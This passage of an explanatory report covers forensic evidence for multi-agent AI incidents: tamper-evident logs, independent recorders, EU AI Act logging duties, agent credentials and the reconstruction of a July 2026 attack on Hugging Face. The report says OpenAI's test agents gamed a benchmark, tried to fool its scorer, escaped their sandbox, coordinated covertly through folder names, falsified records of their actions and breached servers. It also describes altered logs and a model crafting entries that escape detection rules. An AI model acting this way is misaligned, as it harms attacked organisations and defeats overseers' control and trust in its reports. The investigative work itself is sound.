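If somebody later changes 300 to 30, an investigator who recomputes the chain gets 55 where the log has 34. Replacing the 34 with 55 only moves the mismatch to the next entry, where the investigator gets 28 and the log has 12. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints instead of 97, so nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

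Somebody who controls the whole log can still recompute everything after the change, leaving a consistent chain that ends in 28. To detect this, the investigator needs a copy of the original final fingerprint, 12, from a place that person couldn't reach. The copy also exposes entries cut from the end, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the beginning of a valid chain is itself valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, therefore recommends keeping the latest fingerprint and the number of entries outside the system. According to the paper, one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it in the system's current release.

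Sending fingerprints to an outside party is called anchoring. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says anchoring is intentionally limited to proving that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since without detection. If the software wrote a false entry, anchoring preserves it.

### Why it cannot reveal an event nobody recorded

The last column of the table shows the log if the software never recorded the 300 deletions. It has two entries, with fingerprints 51 and 85. An investigator who recomputes the fingerprints gets the same values, and an outside copy of the 85 matches too. The log has perfect integrity, but it is incomplete because the deletions are missing.

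Dai and colleagues tested this on aider, another programming agent. They added a hash chain to its record, then made the software leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never wrote in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the software had computed the hashes from the false record.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no refinement of the chain can reveal actions an agent left out of its log. Suppose an agent sent three emails in March, each with a person's approval, and logged them all. If it had also sent a fourth without approval and not logged it, the log would be identical, and so would its signatures, fingerprints and anchored copies. Any method that reads only these must reach the same verdict in both cases, so it cannot confirm that a person approved every email in the first case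 without wrongly confirming it in the second.

Zhao and colleagues use an invented case to show what a separate record adds. The agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway, which a different team runs, lists four. The extra email could have several explanations. For example, a person might have sent it from the agent's account. They therefore leave open whether the agent broke the rule, and propose that the gateway also record which program sent each message.

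Disproving a claim of this kind takes much less evidence than supporting it. One email that provably lacked approval refutes "a person approved every email", even if half the other records are missing. To support the claim, an investigator needs a record that would have captured every email the agent could send.

### Numbering the entries

Sequence numbers can reveal that a message is missing from a log. Suppose a separate program sits between the orchestrator and the deletion agent and numbers each message as it passes. If somebody later removes message 3, the log runs 1, 2, 4. Numbering each channel separately also shows which channel the missing message belonged to.

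| Channel | Numbers in the log | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to deletion agent | 1, 2, 4 | One message is missing, with unknown content |
| Deletion agent to database | 1 to 4,000 | Nothing is missing before entry 4,000 |
| Shared folder | None | Nothing, because no program recorded this channel |

The numbers have to come from something the agents and their software don't control. If aider had numbered its own entries, it could have left out a reply without leaving a gap in the numbers. The recorder also has to report its latest number regularly, because a missing final entry leaves no gap either.

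The shared folder is the harder problem. If the policy agent left a note about the legal hold there and the deletion agent read it, there would be no visible gap in the message log, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the deletion agent had never received the warning. The statement Sardianos and colleagues want companies to publish beforehand would also list known unrecorded channels. That helps with a folder everybody knows about, but not with a channel the agents discover during the run.

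### HANSARD's five recording points

HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, places recorders at five points that agents must pass through in order to act.

| Recording point | What it would capture in the deleted accounts |
|---|---|
| Model call | The context the orchestrator's model received, and its answer |
| Tool call | The deletion commands and the database's responses |
| Message between agents | The policy report and the deletion instruction |
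| Memory write | Any notes the agents saved for later |
| Delegation | The start of each sub-agent |

The recorders are ordinary programs rather than agents, so they can't take instructions from the messages they record. They keep their signing keys in protected hardware, number and chain their entries, and continuously publish fingerprints to an outside log that accepts additions but no changes. If a number is missing, the system can raise an alarm as soon as the next entry arrives.

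Sardianos and colleagues also consider the possibility that someone who controls part of the recording system is dishonest. They accept that no safeguard within a single organisation can defeat such a person. At best, that organisation's records will contradict those of another, which is why the highest tier of evidence in their design requires records from separately controlled systems.

They also specify how prepared a company must be to reach each tier.

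| Readiness level | What the company arranged beforehand | Highest tier an investigation can reach |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No sealed recording | E0, hypotheses only |
| L1 | A list of recorded channels, and the data needed for replay | E2, a claim about cause |
| L2 | L1 plus standing commitments with other organisations | E3, a claim that names a responsible party |

On this scale, all 16 frameworks in Dai and colleagues' audit would be at L0 unless the companies using them added their own recorders. That is a harsh rating for ordinary logs, but it reflects how little evidence they provide that nothing is missing.

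Sardianos and colleagues have not built HANSARD, so it has no measured detection rates or overheads. They also leave open whether recording at all five points would be practical in a busy system.

### A test of a second record

Dai and colleagues tested a simpler version of the same idea. They kept a ledger outside the agent's software, recording the software's exchanges with the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. They then used a set of rules to compare the ledger with the software's record. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the software's record, and anything found only in that record had been invented or rewritten.

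In the strictest test, for which the researchers fixed the rules before any of the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no inventions or rewrites in the 84 clean records, but found omissions in 15 of them, all real cases of SWE-agent dropping calls. In an earlier test it found 109 of 115 alterations, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions to the rules after reading the records. With only the exceptions they had named in advance, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records.

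They also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would escape detection. It succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts against the original rules. A stricter version of the rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records in one format.

A further experiment showed the value of recording at more than one point. The software gave the model a false test result and wrote the same result in its own record, so the ledger's copy of the model's messages was false too. But the ledger also held the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred.

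The method assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To check this, the researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched exactly. The runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to large systems that run for days.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) focuses on the integrity of records in disputes between organisations. For each action, its system records what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent used, the versions of its code and which other agent, if any, delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid logging it.

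The recorder chains the entries and groups them into batches of 100 by default. It combines the fingerprints in each batch in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets an investigator confirm that an entry belongs to a batch of 100 using seven other fingerprints, without seeing the other 99 entries. The recorder links each batch's fingerprint to the previous batch's and publishes the result on a public blockchain, a ledger kept by many computers so that no single party can rewrite it.

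The researchers altered an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions for each kind of change.

| Change | Found by hash chain alone | With batches | With batches and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two conflicting versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry because no later entry exists to check it against. Two conflicting versions can each be internally consistent, so only the anchored fingerprint shows which one the recorder committed to. The perfect scores confirm that the mathematics works as intended on the changes the researchers chose. They don't cover events that never reach the recorder, since the design explicitly makes completeness a "non-goal". A missing batch can be detected because it breaks the links between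 batches, but an event left out within a batch can't be.

Recording an event typically took 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and each entry used 512 bytes instead of 272. Preparing an anchor, about once every 100 events, took about 30 milliseconds. The researchers estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of entries would be waiting for an anchor at any time, and an intruder could alter them undetected.

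Many companies won't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and that organisations which already agree on a timestamping service may find that service cheaper. The researchers did not test either alternative against their own system.

### What full recording costs

Recording adds little delay. In *Auditable Agents* (2026), Nian, Yuan and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds added per tool call by a program that checks the call and writes a signed, chained record. For the 1,700 calls in the earlier tree of 85 agents, that comes to about 14 seconds, while a single model response can take 1 to 30 seconds. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most of the delay in such systems comes from scanning content and using models to judge it, rather than from logging.

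If each of the 85 agents' conversations grows by 2,000 words per call, saving the full context at every call would take 35.7 million words, or roughly 214 megabytes at six bytes a word. Storing each piece of text only once would take 3.4 million words, or about 20 megabytes. A company with 10,000 such runs a day would need about 2.1 terabytes of storage a day for the full contexts, or 0.2 terabytes if it stored each piece once.

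Reading it is much harder. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 227 hours to read the 3.4 million words from a single run. Investigators can delegate the reading to AI. Wijk and colleagues did this and spent about $400,000 on model use, but they found their AI readers often unreliable. Well-labelled fields can reduce the work. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for one safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the recorder's structured fields returned only that match.

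Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Nian and colleagues concede that keeping complete records can conflict with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they keep. Companies may also be legally required to keep some of the same records.

Encryption offers a partial compromise. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that can make old contents unrecoverable while leaving their fingerprints in place, so the chain still verifies. In the case of the deleted accounts, an investigator might then be able to prove that the orchestrator sent an instruction, but not to read it and discover that the hold was missing. Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own key, so a company can reveal three events out of a thousand. But if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a batch, that key opens every event in it.

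Fingerprints can also help protect trade secrets, such as a company's standing instructions to its agents. Under HANSARD, each organisation would publish only fingerprints and disclose the contents when the law required it. A court could then check that the contents were the original ones, but it could not recover any that the organisation had failed to keep.

### Would recording everything solve the problem?

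Companies have good reason to keep more records than most do now. On the TraceElephant benchmark, for example, the step responsible for a failure was much harder to find without the agents' inputs. Since storage is cheap, a company might record everything and leave the sorting to investigators.

A company can only record what passes through its recorders, and it can't be sure that the agents have no other route. If the agents' own software writes the log, logging more doesn't provide independent evidence of what they did. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest forcing tool calls through a gateway that runs on protected hardware and could prove to outsiders that its code is unmodified. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but the proof could fail if somebody stole the hardware's key.

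Zhao and colleagues recommend a more selective approach, in which a second system keeps its own record of each kind of consequential action and that record is routinely compared with the agents' logs. For the deleted accounts, the second record could be a database log run by a team with no control over the agents. It would need only the time, account number and agent identity for each deletion, which are far less sensitive than the agents' full conversations. An investigator could use it to establish how many accounts the agents deleted, even if the agents' own logs were false. To learn why the 300 accounts under hold were among them, the investigator would still need the policy report and the deletion instruction, preferably from a recorder that neither agent could alter.

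## Who holds the records when several organisations are involved

The case of the deleted accounts has so far involved one company that runs every agent and keeps every record. If it rented the system instead, an employee would type the request into a vendor's website, and the vendor's orchestrator and sub-agents would run on the vendor's servers. These agents would use a language model from a second supplier, and a third would host the customer database. Under EU law, the company renting the system is its deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

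Each deletion now involves five parties, which see different things and may have reasons not to share them.

| Party | What it can see | What it might keep | Why it might refuse to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the employee) | The request and the final answer | Perhaps a copy of the conversation | Fear of blame |
| Deployer | The same, plus logins and its own settings | Login records, the contract | An opponent could use the records in court |
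| Orchestration vendor | Assignments, reports and tool calls | Transcripts | They reveal its standing instructions and its mistakes |
| Model provider | The text sent to the model, and the answers | Requests, the model version | Trade secrets, other people's privacy |
| Tool provider (the database host) | Commands, the account used and the results | The database log, backups | Other customers' data, security |

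The deployer has to explain the loss to the court but has little more than the request and the message that the job was done. The two texts that reveal the omission, the policy report and the deletion instruction, are on the servers of the vendor whose product made the mistake. The model provider also received both texts, but as separate requests from the vendor, mixed in with requests from the vendor's other clients.

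The parties may also delete their records at different times. If the model provider keeps requests for 30 days, the vendor keeps transcripts for 90 and the database host keeps its log for a year, a lawyer who asks about an account after four months will find only the deletions recorded in the database log. Sardianos and colleagues propose that each organisation keep the fingerprints of its records for years, even if it deletes the contents sooner, but the text can't be recovered from the fingerprints.

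The standards that connect these organisations don't make records much easier to obtain. Sardianos and colleagues note that MCP has no built-in audit function and A2A offers only an identifier for matching records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for getting evidence from a model provider, so an investigator without legal powers depends on the provider's cooperation.

### Full, partial and outside-only access

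Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can obtain.

| Access | Evidence | Typical investigator | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (full) | The model's weights and training data, as well as records of its use | The model's developer | A detailed causal explanation |
| Grey-box (partial) | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and settings | A company using another company's model | A partial reconstruction, with probable causes |
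| Black-box (outside only) | Inputs, outputs and timing | A regulator or outside response team | A description of behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

In one example, a financial firm uses another company's AI assistant. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have planted bad examples in its training data, corrupted a document it consults or secretly given it a hostile instruction. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be the cause.

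The firm, with partial access, establishes that the suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured. The model provider, with full access, links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator builds a substitute model and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but can't tell whether the cause was the model or what it was given to read. The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

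Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate these findings as medium, high and low confidence. The ratings are illustrations, since the incident is invented and nobody has yet evaluated the procedure across real investigations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and give indications rather than proof, so "high confidence" seems too strong for a finding that relies on such a method.

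The ranking works better for faults inside a model than for faults between agents. In the case of the deleted accounts, an investigator could find the omission with partial access to the vendor's transcripts, but not with the model's weights alone. When several organisations are involved, a description of "full access" therefore has to include which organisation's records it covers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that access is often fragmented in practice and use the three levels as shorthand.

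They also point out that the longest-lasting evidence, the weights and training data, usually stays with the developer. An outside investigator who arrives a month later may find that the assembled context no longer exists and have no access to the weights or training data.

To deal with silent updates, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped statement linking an output to the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. The regulator in their example would still lack the old model, but it would know that it was testing a different one.

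### Why a valid credential does not show who asked

The database host carried out the deletions because the deletion agent presented a valid credential (data that proves permission to use an account). The host's log can show that the account had permission to delete records, but not whether the employee's request, the orchestrator's mistake or a sentence on a hostile web page led the agent to use that permission. If the agent had borrowed the employee's own login, the log would list the 4,000 account deletions under the employee's name.

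Current work on agent identity aims to distinguish an agent from the person it acts for. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for logging in to websites, wants agents to prove their identity and what that person has allowed them to do. Researchers have proposed adding agent credentials to OAuth 2.0, the standard behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". A delegation record for the deleted accounts might contain the following:

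| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| On behalf of | The employee |
| Delegated by | The orchestrator |
| Acting agent | The deletion agent |
| Permitted action | Delete inactive customer accounts |
| Valid | 14:00 to 14:30 |
| Run | The trace identifier |

If the deployer's identity system and the vendor's orchestrator each signed their part of the record, an investigator could trace the authority for the deletion back to the employee without trusting the deletion agent. The database host could store the record beside each deletion, which would preserve the link to the employee even if the vendor lost its transcripts.

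The record would not show that the employee wanted to lose the 300 accounts under legal hold, because the phrase "inactive customer accounts" covers all 4,000 accounts. Every signature would also remain valid if a hostile web page led the agent to misuse its permission. A permission limited to the 3,700 accounts that were safe to delete would have prevented the loss, but whoever issued it would have needed to check the policy report first.

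OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs the requests it sends to websites, so a site can check that a request came from the agent and not an impostor. The signature identifies the agent but not the customer it is acting for. Orchestrators create agents that may exist for only a few minutes, so those agents need credentials that are just as temporary. Other agents keep working after the user has logged out, and a company has to decide whether they still have permission. According to Sardianos and colleagues, no identity standard now in use traces an agent's authority back to a person.

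Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. In 2026 the American standards institute, NIST, launched an AI agent standards initiative, and its cybersecurity centre is studying how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents. This work would help investigators connect an action to an agent, but it doesn't cover which logs companies should keep or for how long. China's internet regulator has called for a central register where people could look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities. This could help an investigator find the company behind an unfamiliar agent, but not the person who gave it a task.

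### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act includes requirements to record events, keep logs and report serious incidents. Most of them apply to "high-risk" systems, such as certain systems for biometric identification, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. A system that clears out inactive customer accounts would probably not be high-risk, so these rules might not require the deployer in the example to keep any logs.

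*Article 12*, published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", though Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe this as traceability sufficient to reconstruct how the system functioned. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record details such as when each use began and ended. It doesn't mention the text given to a model, messages between agents or a shared identifier.

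The EU AI Act requires two parties to keep these logs. *Article 19* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. *Article 26* (European Commission edition) covers the deployer. Each must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short compared with how long intruders stay undetected and how long lawsuits take.

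A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. *Article 73*, also published by the European Commission, requires the provider to report to the authorities as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days if somebody has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete if a complete one follows.

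The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This helps protect evidence, but it covers the provider's own investigation and would not obviously stop a separate model supplier from retiring the model on schedule.

In July 2026 the EU postponed several of these duties, partly because the technical standards were late (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

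| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Automatic recording (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Providers keep logs (Article 19) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployers keep logs and pass on incidents (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Providers report serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |

The earlier date applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and the later one applies to AI in products already regulated under the other EU laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

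artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. It may therefore have little effect before December 2027.

The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that Article 55 separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover this duty.

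### Do these duties assume a single operator?

Sardianos and colleagues object that the Act's duties assume an operator that controls its own logs, but when a system's agents come from several organisations, nobody holds the whole record.

The objection is weaker when one vendor sells a complete system. If the rented system were high-risk, the vendor would be its provider and would have to keep the transcripts it controls. The deployer would have to keep its own logs and report incidents to the vendor. An authority could then ask both for their records.

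It is much stronger when a company assembles the system itself. Suppose the deployer had written its own orchestrator and used A2A to send the policy check to one outside agent and the deletions to another. It would then be both provider and deployer, but it would control only the orchestrator's logs. The phrase "under their control" excuses the company from keeping logs that others hold, but does not require those others to keep them. The outside agents' operators would have a duty under Articles 19 and 26 only if they were themselves providers or deployers of a high-risk system.

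Contracts could fill part of this gap. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But an agreement can meet this duty without covering everything an investigator would want, because Article 12 doesn't require records that can be linked to each other.

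The same regulation lets the AI Office inspect premises, copy records, demand access to a system and order a company to retain any data the Office considers necessary. These powers cover only certain systems, mainly those whose model and surrounding software come from the same company or group. National authorities supervise most other systems, but the regulation doesn't give them the power to order retention. The clearest power to preserve records therefore applies mainly where one company already holds most of them.

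An international group of experts convened by Singapore in May 2026 included auditability among its ten principles for managing agents. Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The group asks developers to record tool calls and their results, rejected plans, and how retrieved information influenced decisions. When several agents work together, it makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping the records coherent across agents and organisations.

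That choice is sensible because the orchestrator's operator is usually the only party that handles every assignment and report. But the same operator made the mistake that lost the 300 accounts, so the deployer would be wise to require its own copy of the records as the system runs. The principle is voluntary, and it is harder to apply when an outside agent starts its own sub-agents, because two organisations then run orchestration layers.

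People harmed by such a system face the same difficulty in court. Sardianos and colleagues note that the EU has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. The directive would have let courts presume causation in some cases unless the defendant rebutted it. Without that presumption, a claimant may depend more heavily on records that the defendants hold.

### The Commission's planned investigations

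The Commission is seeking information from two companies about incidents that began inside their test environments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude models attacked three organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to a Commission official quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

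In October 2026 the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an article on the Italian technology news site Punto Informatico. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

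On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

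Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It contains exemptions for research, and some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

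OpenAI and Anthropic hold the records of their own tests, while the organisations their agents attacked can see only what reached their own systems. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to use the Act to make either company hand over the rest.

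## The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about the July 2026 attack, and both published much of what they found. A third account came from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, who spent six days working inside OpenAI. No other incident involving a large group of agents is as well documented, but the three accounts conflict on who acted and why.

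### The attack

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. To measure the models' full abilities, the company had switched off some safeguards. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access.

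The agents did share one service, Artifactory, from which they installed software. On 8 July, agents began leaving one another messages there in the names of folders they created. Within hours they worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents believed that the scorer, the program that graded them, would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent much of the next five days trying to fool it.

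The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, and took over a sandbox that someone else had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face in a public dataset. The next morning it uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets, and that afternoon agents began running their own commands there. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

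Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity in its systems, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

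The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident because the same credentials, server name and storage account appeared in both sets of records.

### Three accounts of the same events

In late July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. OpenAI's report and the one by Wijk and colleagues both appeared on 26 August.

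| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Logs from the Modal sandbox and its own platform | Its own systems' logs, transcripts, files the agents had stored elsewhere | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | April to July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| Scale | About 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters | A table of dated technical events | About 1,200 agents, 700 of them in the attack |
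| Who acted | One autonomous agent | Many agents, running two models | Many agents, with several coordinators |
| Main motive | Stealing the solutions | Finding the solutions | Learning how the scorer worked |

The figures in the third row are counts of different things, so they don't contradict one another. A cluster is a group of related actions, about three on average, so the number of clusters, 6,280, is not the number of agents. The actions Hugging Face recovered average about 25 for each of the 700 attacking agents.

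Hugging Face had more evidence than most victims of an attack because its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal sandbox while stopping the intrusion. They then matched those logs to their own. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of the recovered actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had breached any of Hugging Face's servers. Without the sandbox logs, the company would probably have missed much of that preparation.

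### One agent or 700?

Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" working through many short-lived sandboxes. The technical timeline refers throughout to "the agent".

This may have been partly shorthand for the attacker, but Hugging Face also had little evidence to count the agents by. They shared tools and stolen credentials, and sent many of their commands through the same sandbox. The message board, which showed that they were separate agents dividing up the work, was inside OpenAI. OpenAI first disclosed the message board on 5 August, after Hugging Face had published its timeline (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

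The number of agents involved matters a great deal for preventing another attack, though it hardly affected Hugging Face's immediate response, because the company had to close the same holes and replace the same passwords either way. An attack by a single agent suggests a problem with how one model pursues its task, but if hundreds of agents join after reading one another's messages, that suggests an additional problem with how they respond to other agents. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that over 90% of them quickly took part.

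The outside view could also give a misleading impression of how the attack ended. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, but a large share of the agents had already stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. These included all 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The transcripts end there without an explanation. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process stopped the agents, but they don't know what it was.

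### Solutions or the scorer?

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark. OpenAI also described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were looking for the scorer, or for solutions or records of earlier attempts. They had AI agents classify the reasons given in the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records were for about 30%.

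The researchers had no time to check these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want records of earlier attempts because they contained solutions, or because they showed how the scorer had graded those attempts. But the researchers' conclusion is more convincing than Hugging Face's because the agents could already compute the flags but lacked a way to make a flag appear legitimate.

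Hugging Face couldn't have determined the agents' motive from its own records, since an agent looking for solutions and one looking for clues about the scorer could have downloaded the same files. The evidence that agents were looking for clues about the scorer came from their reasoning text and their messages to one another. The motive matters in practice because better protection for the solutions would have done little to discourage agents that wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

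### From 1.2 million entries to 70,000 messages

Wijk and colleagues started with a copy of the part of Artifactory that held the main message board, which contained about 20 million files and folders. The agents began their messages with "zz" because the tool they used listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages first. About 1.2 million entries had this prefix. With help from an OpenAI researcher, the team checked a sample of the other entries and found no sign of deliberate communication.

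Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files. A folder name can hold only a short text, so agents sharing a file split it into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The team identified 5,855 files, which accounted for 87% of the entries, and decoded 4,489 of them. It also found about 63,000 ordinary messages. Allowing for a few thousand more among the entries it couldn't classify, the team estimated a total of over 70,000 messages and files.

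A second count, which started from the transcripts, produced about 110,000 messages. Wijk and colleagues think this is too high, mainly because it includes failed attempts to post, which appear in the transcripts but not on the board.

### Finding the right transcripts

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so someone had to choose which transcripts to examine. For the team's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the flaws the agents had exploited.

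To find out how much this selection missed, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, they matched only three to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and matched six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

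For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler, broader rule. It searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board, and found 1,196. Some were already in the first set, so the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six to an agent but not a specific action. They couldn't find the author of the last one.

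They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and contained a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Tracing 93 messages in a sample of 100 is consistent with true coverage anywhere between about 86% and 97%. But a separate estimate, based on how often the agents' environments had reset, also suggested that only a small share was missing.

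The test works because the board and the transcripts are different records of the same messages. It can't detect activity that left no message on the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory, but agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face itself.

The broader search also changed the findings. The team did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified records of their own actions. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some large project, was part of the name of an agent that had been organising much of the work.

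### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available.

Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They estimated the times in between by counting entries. If an agent saw that it was 10:00 at entry 200 in its transcript and 10:30 at entry 260, they would date entry 220 to 10:10.

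They tested this by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The real accuracy is probably somewhat lower, since known times tend to be close together and the test couldn't measure errors in places where known times were sparse.

For the main steps of the attack, the estimates agree closely with OpenAI's table of events.

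| Step | Agent | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found Hugging Face credentials | 38148c | 10 July, about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| Made a server disclose secrets | 38148c | 11 July, about 04:40 | 04:38 |
| First ran a command on a server | JAN183411 | 11 July, about 16:00 | 16:07 |

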